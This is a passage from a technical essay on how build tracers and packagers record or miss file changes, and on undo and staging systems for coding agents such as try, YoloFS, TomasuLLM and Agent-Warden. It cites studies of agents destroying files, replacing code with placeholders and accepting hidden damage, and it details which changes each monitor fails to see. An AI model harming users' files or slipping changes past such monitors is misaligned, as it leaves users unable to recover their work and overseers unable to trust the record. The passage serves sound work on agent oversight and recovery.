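`docs` appears because `mv` opened the directory before moving the file. Its entry contains no information about the move, because fabricate can't read a directory as a file and hashes the directory's name instead. The hash would be the same whether the script had moved no files into `docs` or a hundred.

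The record would be worse on an ARM machine, because fabricate doesn't trace `renameat`. It would detect only that sed opened `config.yml` for reading, so it would list the file as an input, again with a hash of the new contents. A reader of the record would conclude that the script had changed nothing.

The entry would also cause fabricate to act wrongly later. If the user restored `old.sql` from a backup and ran the script through fabricate again, all three hashes would match, so fabricate would treat the command as up to date and skip it. Running `autoclean` instead would delete `config.yml`, as it did the hand-written settings file in the earlier example.

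### Changes that tup and Bazel reject

tup runs a command only as part of a rule, and the rule has to list the command's outputs. Listing `config.yml` doesn't work, because it is a hand-written file that already exists. In a bug report to Mozilla, tup stopped while reading a Tupfile because a rule declared `mozilla-config.h.pp` as an output and an ordinary file already had that name. The error message suggested either deleting the file and trying again or changing the rule. Deleting `config.yml` would destroy the contents that sed was supposed to edit.

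If the rule lists no outputs, the script runs and tup then reports the write to `config.yml` as an error. Because tup usually discards undeclared files, it should discard sed's new version and leave the old one in the project. This depends on sed creating a new file and renaming it. tup can keep such a file out of the project, but its manual doesn't cover whether it can do the same with text that a command appends directly to an existing file.

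The manual also doesn't cover deleting or moving an existing hand-written file. Shal's test *t4193-remove.sh* runs a program that creates `temp.txt` and deletes it, under a rule with no outputs, and passes only if tup accepts this. But `old.sql` and `notes.txt` existed before the script started. Refusing both operations would fit tup's other rules, since a command that removes a source file could break every other command that reads it.

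tup's error could easily lead a user to assume that the command had no effect. In the log quoted in *Debugging a program built with tup*, tup reports an undeclared write and also reports that the command failed because of errors in processing its output dependencies. tup does this processing after the command has run, so the script in the example has already changed `.git/config` and `.bashrc`, and tup doesn't restore either of them.

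tup might also prevent step 6, though only by accident. According to its manual, tup passes just one environment variable, `PATH`, to commands by default. `systemctl --user` normally needs another variable, `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR`, to find the user's service manager. The table assumes that the Tupfile exports this variable and that `systemctl` can reach the service manager.

The Bazel example assumes a rule that declares `config.yml`, `old.sql`, `notes.txt` and one file in `docs` as inputs, and saves the script's printed output in a declared log file. The staging directory then contains a link for each input.

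Surprisingly, the edit to `config.yml` appears to work. Appending to the file with `echo` would fail, as in the `sales.csv` example, but `sed` creates a temporary file in the staging directory, where it is allowed to write, and renames it over the link. This leaves an edited `config.yml` in the directory, and `sed` exits without an error. Bazel then deletes the directory, including the edit. In steps 2 and 3, `rm` and `mv` change only links, in a directory that Bazel also deletes.

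Step 4 fails because Git normally finds no repository in the staging directory, which has no `.git`. If the script gave Git the project's absolute path, Git would find the repository but couldn't create `config.lock` on the read-only disk. The append to `.bashrc` fails because the home directory is read-only too.

Bazel may still report success. A shell script without `set -e` continues after an error and returns the exit status of its last command. If `systemctl` succeeds, the action succeeds, even though Git and the shell printed errors and none of the first five changes reached the project or the home directory. With `set -e` at the top, the script would stop at the `git` line and never restart the service.

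The Linux sandbox doesn't protect `app.db`. A program can still connect to a socket on a read-only file system, so `systemctl` can reach systemd, which restarts the service outside the sandbox. Bazel's option to block an action's network access wouldn't help either, because systemd's socket is a path on the local disk.

### What CDE and ReproZip keep

CDE comes close to saving the old `config.yml`. With the project and the package on one file system, the events should be:

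1. sed opens `config.yml` for reading, and CDE adds a hard link to the file in its package.
2. sed creates the temporary file, and CDE links that too.
3. The kernel renames the temporary file to `config.yml`. The old version no longer has a name in the project, but CDE's hard link still refers to it.
4. CDE repeats the rename in the package. The link to the new version replaces the link to the old one, and the old contents are gone.

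Between steps 3 and 4, the package holds the only remaining name for the old configuration, which CDE would have preserved if it had left the package alone. The same happens with `.git/config`, which CDE doesn't filter out. CDE also deletes `old.sql` from the package, if it had linked the file there.

When the package is on another disk, CDE makes a real copy of each file just after a program opens it. The shell opens `.bashrc` for appending, which doesn't empty the file, and CDE copies it before `echo` writes the new line. The copy therefore contains the old version of `.bashrc`.

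Putting the package on another disk makes things worse for `config.yml`. CDE copies sed's temporary file when sed creates it, while it is still empty, and doesn't update the copy later. When CDE repeats the rename, the empty copy should replace the copy of the old configuration. So a user who chose another disk to preserve old versions would recover `.bashrc` but find `config.yml` empty, and `.git/config` empty for the same reason.

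ReproZip has the fullest list of the five tools, with three of the six changes. Its rows for the first step would be, in simplified form:

```
FILE_READ                 /home/ana/project/config.yml
FILE_WRITE                /home/ana/project/sedq7Rk2f
FILE_READ  + FILE_LINK    /home/ana/project/sedq7Rk2f
FILE_WRITE + FILE_LINK    /home/ana/project/config.yml
```

From these rows and the order of their timestamps, a tool could infer that a process read `config.yml`, wrote a new file and replaced the old one with it. The rows for `.git/config` would show the same pattern. The row for the shell's write to `.bashrc` wouldn't show whether the shell added a line or replaced the whole file.

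ReproZip's database has no row for the deletion of `old.sql`. At most, it has a row showing that `rm` looked up the file's metadata. A reader might conclude from that row that the file still existed at the end of the run.

### Four causes of missing changes

The gaps in the table have four causes. Some are developers' choices, which other developers could reverse, and others are limits of the method.

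#### The tool doesn't watch the operation

This is why fabricate and ReproZip miss the deletion of `old.sql`, and why they and CDE miss the move of `notes.txt`. The omissions are a design choice, since ptrace can stop a process at `unlinkat` and `renameat2` as easily as at `openat`.

Reversing the choice can take more than adding a name to a list, though. If fabricate's developers added `unlinkat` and a pattern for it, the log would show the deletion of `old.sql`, but fabricate would still drop the file because it no longer exists. Even if they removed that check, fabricate would leave the file out of `.deps`, because it adds only outputs it can hash, and it can't hash a missing file.

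Adding a pattern for `renameat2` has a similar problem. `mv` gives the destination as `notes.txt` relative to file descriptor 3, which refers to the open directory `docs`. If the new pattern ignored the descriptor, as the existing one for `openat` does, fabricate would look for `notes.txt` in the project's top directory. `mv` has just moved the file out of that directory, so fabricate would treat it as nonexistent.

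#### The tool filters out the path

fabricate and tup both leave out `.git/config` and `.bashrc` on purpose.

In fabricate, a user can reverse the choice with two settings in the build script:

```
main(dirs=['.', '/home/ana'], ignoreprefix='_svn')
```

The first setting adds the home directory to the places that fabricate covers. The second makes fabricate ignore directories whose names start with `_svn` instead of a dot. The `_svn` prefix is suggested in the source code for some Subversion users. With both settings, fabricate should record `.git/config` and `.bashrc` as outputs.

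An empty prefix makes fabricate drop every file instead of turning off the filter. Fabricate puts a slash in front of the prefix and drops any path that contains the result. With an empty prefix, the result is a single slash, which every path contains.

tup gives users less control. Its list of hidden names, which includes `.git`, has no setting to change it. The option `updater.warnings` only turns off the warning, which would remove the one sign that the script had changed `.git/config`. For `.bashrc`, a user could try `updater.full_deps`, despite its problems with programs that write outside the project.

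#### Another process tree did the work

All five tools miss the change that the service makes to `app.db` while the script runs. This limit comes from following a command's processes, so tracing more system calls wouldn't remove it. The service doesn't descend from the script, use tup's mounted file system or run in Bazel's staging directory.

tup does notice the change afterwards, by a different method. Each time a user runs tup, it scans the project for files whose modification times have changed, so the next run would find the new `app.db`. On Linux, users can also run a monitor that receives notice of file changes from the kernel and updates tup's database as they happen. Both methods detect changes by any process.

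tup leaves two gaps for undo. It treats the new `app.db` as an ordinary edit by the user, with no link to the script, and it has no copy of the old version. A scan when the script ends might also come too early, because `systemctl` can return before the service has finished writing. The monitor would catch a later write but still couldn't attribute it to the script.

#### The tool kept a name or hash but no contents

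fabricate has a hash of the new `config.yml`, and ReproZip has the names of three changed files. CDE's package contains whole files, but on one file system they are the new versions, which the user already has. None of this is enough to restore the old configuration.

This is a choice in CDE and ReproZip, since both could copy a file at ptrace's first stop. Because fabricate only reads strace's log afterwards, its developers would have to replace strace with their own tracer to do the same.

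Fixing the first two causes often exposes this one. With the two settings above, fabricate would have hashes for `.git/config` and `.bashrc` but still couldn't restore either file. With better handling of `unlinkat`, ReproZip could report that `rm` had deleted `old.sql`, but the user couldn't get the file back.

If the script had also sent a message to a customer or changed a row in a database on another machine, that effect would not appear in any file record, and restoring every file on the user's disk would not reverse it.

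## How tools for coding agents use tracing and staging

None of the five tools reliably saves a file's prior contents, because builds and packages rarely need them. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do save them, and most were designed with coding agents in mind. They usually run a command against a temporary layer, so its changes don't reach the user's files until the user accepts them. One design, NaSh, instead lets the command change the real files and keeps the old versions.

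### try: reviewing changes before applying them

The command-line tool `try` runs another command against a temporary layer and then lists what it changed. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe how it does this without administrator rights or any change to the command. A user types `try` in front of the command. For `task.sh`, the script from the previous section, the list should look roughly like this:

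```
/home/ana/project/config.yml        (modified)
/home/ana/project/old.sql           (deleted)
/home/ana/project/notes.txt         (deleted)
/home/ana/project/docs/notes.txt    (created)
/home/ana/project/.git/config       (modified)
/home/ana/.bashrc                   (modified)
```

The move appears as a deletion and a creation. The list covers all five changes that the script makes directly, whereas ReproZip's database would show three of the script's six changes.

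`try` uses OverlayFS, a Linux file system that combines two directories into one view. The lower directory holds the user's real files, and the upper one starts empty. When a command first writes to an existing file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper directory, and the command changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a *whiteout* in the upper directory, which hides the file from the command. Neither operation changes the real file. OverlayFS captures changes whether `mv` calls `rename` or `renameat2`, and even when a Go program bypasses the C library.

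When the command ends, the user can apply all, some or none of its changes. To apply them, `try` moves each new file over the old one and deletes every file that has a whiteout. It doesn't appear to keep the versions it replaces, so a user who accepts a change and later finds a mistake in it can't use `try` to reverse it.

Each run of `try` has its own upper directory, which holds the changes made by the command and any process it starts, so the changes can be attributed to that command. The `-N` option keeps the directory under a name, and `-L` runs a later command on top of it. An agent's second command can then use files from the first before either command's changes are applied to the real project. The `-t` option adds an strace log that lists file accesses in order, including failed ones.

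Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 programs and found that applying the changes left the same files as an ordinary run. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long with `try` as without it. Some of the added time is fixed. A program that creates no files still took 165 milliseconds, mostly for setup and cleanup, which would hardly matter to someone waiting for a language model. Creating 10,000 small files took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to leave the sandbox.

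A process under `try` can't switch to another user or work on another user's files, so `sudo apt install` would probably fail. `try` is also meant to protect against accidents, and a malicious program might find a way around it.

Several students have run whole agent sessions under `try` and inspected the changes before accepting them. Users often discarded a command's changes because the command had written outside the expected directory or changed more files than expected.

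`try` is linked to build research mainly through other researchers' use of it. The systems hS and Incr run shell commands under `try` to find which commands depend on each other. hS uses these dependencies to run commands out of order, and Incr uses them to avoid repeating work. Lamprou and colleagues cite the build tool Riker as the source of one of their test programs, but they don't describe `try` as derived from Riker.

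### YoloFS: a journal with the previous state

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 207 of them, the agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Of these 207, 44% involved writes, such as replacing source code with placeholders, and 39% involved deletions. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project, which fabricate and tup don't track by default. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable. People are more likely to report disasters than small mistakes, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm, but they do show that an undo tool has to cover more than the project directory.

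Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them. They objected to OverlayFS because renaming an existing file makes it copy the whole file, and because a single upper directory mixes the changes from all commands. Giving each command its own layer would separate the changes, but every layer adds another place to search for a file. In their tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the kernel.

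YoloFS stores file names separately from file contents. New contents go in numbered files, and a table in memory links each changed path to a numbered file, a file on the original disk, or nothing, so a rename changes only the table.

YoloFS also writes each change to the table in a journal, together with what the path referred to before. Suppose one command adds a line to `notes.txt` and then renames it to `minutes.txt`. In simplified form, the journal would contain:

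```
stage    notes.txt as file 1          before: original notes.txt
rename   notes.txt to minutes.txt     before: file 1; nothing
mark     end of command
```

From these entries, a tool can determine that `minutes.txt` didn't exist before the command and that the old text is still in the original `notes.txt`. ReproZip's rows for the same command wouldn't show either fact. If a later command edits `minutes.txt` again, YoloFS creates another numbered file, so the agent can return to the state after any earlier command.

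YoloFS ties changes to commands using hooks, which are programs that an agent runs automatically at certain points. Its hooks for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini run every shell command through YoloFS, which puts a marker in the journal after each one. The entries between consecutive markers belong to one command. If an agent ran two commands at the same time in one session, their entries would presumably be mixed.

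Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code style deleted two source files. After each command, the agent received a list of the files that had changed. It noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. In one of these 3, the command copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment.

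Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. The list of changes clearly helped, but the projects had at most 41 lines of code. An agent could more easily overlook two deleted files in the list if a command had changed thousands of files.

YoloFS was nearly as fast as ext4 in a developer workflow that repeatedly changed and built the Linux kernel. The main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. Committing puts the new versions on the real disk, so here too the user apparently can't undo changes after accepting them.

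YoloFS and tup's file system both receive each operation before it takes effect, but this similarity isn't evidence that YoloFS derives from tup. Zhong and colleagues name no build tool or packager in their paper's related-work section. They do cite ClearCase, but as a version control system.

### TomasuLLM: a build tool inside an agent's sandbox

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the build tool Riker to trace the shell commands an agent runs in its sandbox. To save time, a smaller model predicts the next commands while the agent waits for one to finish, and TomasuLLM starts them early.

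Suppose the agent is about to edit `report.c`, and the smaller model predicts that it will then run `make test`:

1. TomasuLLM makes a *copy-on-write* copy of the sandbox, which shares unchanged files with the original.
2. It runs `make test` in the copy. Riker records which files the command read or wrote, and which it looked for and didn't find.
3. The agent finishes its edit and asks for `make test`.
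4. TomasuLLM checks whether the files that the test read are still the same and the missing ones are still missing. Here `report.c` has changed, so it deletes the copy and runs the test normally.

If nothing relevant had changed, TomasuLLM would have returned the finished result and kept the copy's changes. Deleting a copy also removes any changes to source files, but restarting a build in Rattle does not.

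Yu and colleagues checked 4,010 decisions about whether to reuse a result and found no result that TomasuLLM had wrongly accepted. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that one command looked for but didn't find and another command later created. TomasuLLM caught all 20. This tests for missing reads more directly than mkcheck's test does, because the researchers knew which dependencies should turn up. It doesn't test whether a tool could reverse every change, and TomasuLLM can't undo a command once it has accepted the result.

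On three sets of coding tasks, the agent was on average 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. Recording a command added 0.1 to 1 second. Copying the sandbox took 0.08 seconds for a command that only read files, but 3 to 5.5 seconds for a test that needed its own copy of some data.

Riker's trace covers the command's process tree, so it leaves out detached background processes, database servers and services on other machines. TomasuLLM doesn't run a command early if it can't determine what the command depends on or changes. For example, it restarts a service in the normal order and holds back any test that needs the restarted service.

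### NaSh: changing the real files and keeping the old ones

A temporary layer hides changes from the user's other programs. If an agent corrects a web page in a layer, a browser running outside the layer still shows the old page. The user can accept the change to see it, but can then no longer undo it.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose an *inverse overlay* in *NaSh*. A command writes to the real files, and the old versions go into a separate layer for that command. The shell can undo the command by restoring the old versions, or accept it permanently by deleting them. It could delete them automatically when the disk fills up. Programs read the current files directly, so a long history takes up space but doesn't slow them down.

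NaSh is a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. The paper sketches how it would work but doesn't test a finished system. Of the designs here, it comes closest to what an agent's user needs, because people often discover a mistake only after using the changed files for a while.

### Linking a change to a command

`try`, YoloFS and TomasuLLM start each command themselves, so they can give each one its own layer or journal entries. A monitor that only observes the machine has to match the processes it sees with the agent's log.

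Matching logged commands to processes can go wrong when commands look alike. Suppose two subagents run `python build.py` at about the same time, and one of the processes deletes `notes.txt`. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that looks for a process matching each logged command. If it finds more than one, it leaves the link blank, since blaming the wrong agent could be worse than blaming none. But if the monitor missed one of the processes, the other looks like the only match, and the tool may link it to the wrong command. The version that runs on several operating systems checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss short ones. It was also slow, with median overheads of 62.3% to 408.8% on three workloads.

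*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) observes processes from inside the kernel using eBPF, a Linux facility that checks that small programs are safe and then runs them in the kernel. It marks the agent's process, every process the agent starts, every ordinary file these processes write to, and every process that later reads one of those files. If an agent writes a script and a scheduled job runs it an hour later, Agent-Warden can connect the job's changes to the agent, even though the job isn't in the agent's process tree. The marks can spread too far, because a program that only reads one of the agent's files is also marked.

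In tests by Cui and colleagues, this added only 0.2–3.5% to running time. But Agent-Warden couldn't serve as a change record. It tracks reads, writes and renames but not deletions, and it counts a write only if at least one byte was written. The mistaken command `sort names.txt > names.txt` empties the file without writing any bytes, so under these rules Agent-Warden would not record the change. It also acts after an operation has succeeded, too late to save the old contents.

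*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to observe an agent's system calls and its encrypted exchanges with its language model. This could help an investigator find the request that led to a change. For undo, it is simpler to number each command when it starts and attach that number to everything its process tree does.

### Turning an access record into a change record

To use an access record for undo, a tool needs to add four things to it: each file's prior contents, the order of operations, the command's number, and each file's state after the command. The following procedure collects them and could run at ptrace's first stop or in a file system.

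```
before command C changes anything:
    for each path that the change affects:
        save its contents and metadata, or note that it is unused
    add C, the operation, the paths and the saved states to the log
    let the change go ahead; if it fails, remove the entry

when C ends:
    for each path in C's entries:
        note its hash and metadata, or that it is unused

to undo C:
    for each path in C's entries:
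        if its state is no longer what C left, stop and ask the user
    for each of C's entries, newest first:
        if C created the file, delete it
        if C altered or deleted it, restore the saved version
        if C renamed it, move it back and restore any file it replaced
```

The metadata includes the owner, the permissions and, for a symbolic link, its target. One copy per path is enough for each command, unless a rename or deletion has changed which file the path refers to. A rename to an unused name requires no copy.

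Undoing changes in reverse order matters because later changes can depend on earlier ones. For example, `rm -r drafts` deletes the files in the directory first and then the directory, so the tool has to recreate the directory before it can restore the files.

Suppose `notes.txt` is a 20-line list of tasks. An agent adds a line in one command and renames the file in the next, and then Ana, the user, corrects a date in the first line:

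| Event | `notes.txt` | `minutes.txt` | New log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | version A | unused | none |
| command 7: `echo "Call Eve" >> notes.txt` | version B | unused | 7: altered `notes.txt`; saved version A |
| command 8: `mv notes.txt minutes.txt` | unused | version B | 8: renamed `notes.txt`; `minutes.txt` was unused |
| Ana's edit | unused | version C | none |

If Ana had not edited the file, undoing both commands would be easy. The tool would start with command 8, find version B in `minutes.txt` as expected, and move the file back to `notes.txt`. It would then find version B in `notes.txt`, where command 7 had left it, and restore version A.

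Ana's edit makes the check for command 8 fail, because `minutes.txt` now holds version C. The tool should stop and explain why. It can still offer to reverse the rename, since moving the file back keeps her correction. Command 7 is harder to reverse, because restoring version A would remove the agent's line but also bring back the wrong date.

Here the tool can compare the three versions, as version control systems do when they merge changes. The agent added a line at the end and Ana changed the first line, so the tool can remove the agent's line and keep Ana's date. If both had changed the same line, Ana would have to choose which change to keep. Either way, the tool should save version C before undoing anything, so that she can reverse the undo.

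If Ana asks to undo only command 7, the tool won't find `notes.txt`, because command 8 moved it. The log records that move, so the tool can suggest undoing command 8 first.

Unlike Hermes Agent's check before a rollback, this procedure also records the state of files after shell commands run, so it can distinguish a change made by `sed -i` from one Ana made.

### Tracing compared with layers and snapshots

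There is a good case for leaving tracing out. A tracer has to interpret each kind of system call correctly, and fabricate, CDE and ReproZip all miss changes because they interpret some calls incorrectly. A snapshot doesn't depend on interpreting system calls, and neither does a layer, because every change to the files it covers has to pass through it.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose undo log covers only changes made with its own tools. To catch changes made by shell commands, OpenDev also takes snapshots in a hidden Git repository. A file system layer that records an agent's changes usually takes up little space. In an example from Turso, a database company, an agent changes 1 MB of a 10 GB project, and the layer in Turso's AgentFS file system takes up only about 1 MB. But AgentFS copies a whole file on the first write, so changing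 one line of a 1 GB file would take up another 1 GB.

Snapshots can include running programs. If a tool restores only `config.yml`, a server that has already read the agent's version may keep using those settings. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores the memory of the sandbox's processes along with its files, which would also return the server to its earlier state.

What layers and snapshots lack is the history behind a change:

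| | Trace of the process tree | Separate layer for each command | Snapshots before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files | those whose system calls the tracer handles | all changes made through the layer | all differences in the chosen directories |
| Prior contents | only if the tracer saves them | yes, until the user accepts the changes | yes |
| Command responsible | yes | yes | uncertain if anything else was running |
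| Files the command read | yes | no | no |
| Order of changes within a command | yes | no | no |
| Changes by an outside service | no | no | yes, but not their cause |

File reads matter when the user wants to undo one command and keep a later one. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of installing two packages, the second of which depends on the first. Removing only the first breaks the second, even if the two commands changed different files. Comparing file versions wouldn't reveal the problem. Gyawali and colleagues expect that finding such conflicts would require a trace of all file reads, along with hints from the applications.

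Some tools combine tracing and staging. *Caruca* (2025), a system that works out how shell commands behave, runs each command in an OverlayFS layer under strace. It gets the changed files from the layer and the order of operations from the trace. `try` does the same with its `-t` option, and TomasuLLM combines Riker's trace with copies of the sandbox.

To undo changes, a tool should restore files from the layer or the saved versions and use the trace to explain the changes. It can also check the trace against the layer or saved versions after each command. If the layer shows that `notes.txt` has moved and the trace has no rename, the tracer has missed a call. The user can still get the file back, which might not be possible with a trace alone, and the tool can warn that its list of what the command read may be incomplete too.

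Tracing can also reduce the number of snapshots. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75% of an agent's turns changed nothing that recovery would need. Its system uses eBPF to detect what each turn changed, and skips the snapshot or takes a smaller one where it can. This cut saved data by up to 87%. However, it makes gaps in tracing more serious, because if the monitor misses a change, the system might skip a snapshot that the user later needs.

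In the last step of `task.sh`, an outside service rewrites `app.db`, so the tool also needs a snapshot of the real project directory from before the script ran. The snapshot would provide the old version of `app.db`, and the trace would suggest a likely cause by showing that `systemctl` had contacted the service manager.
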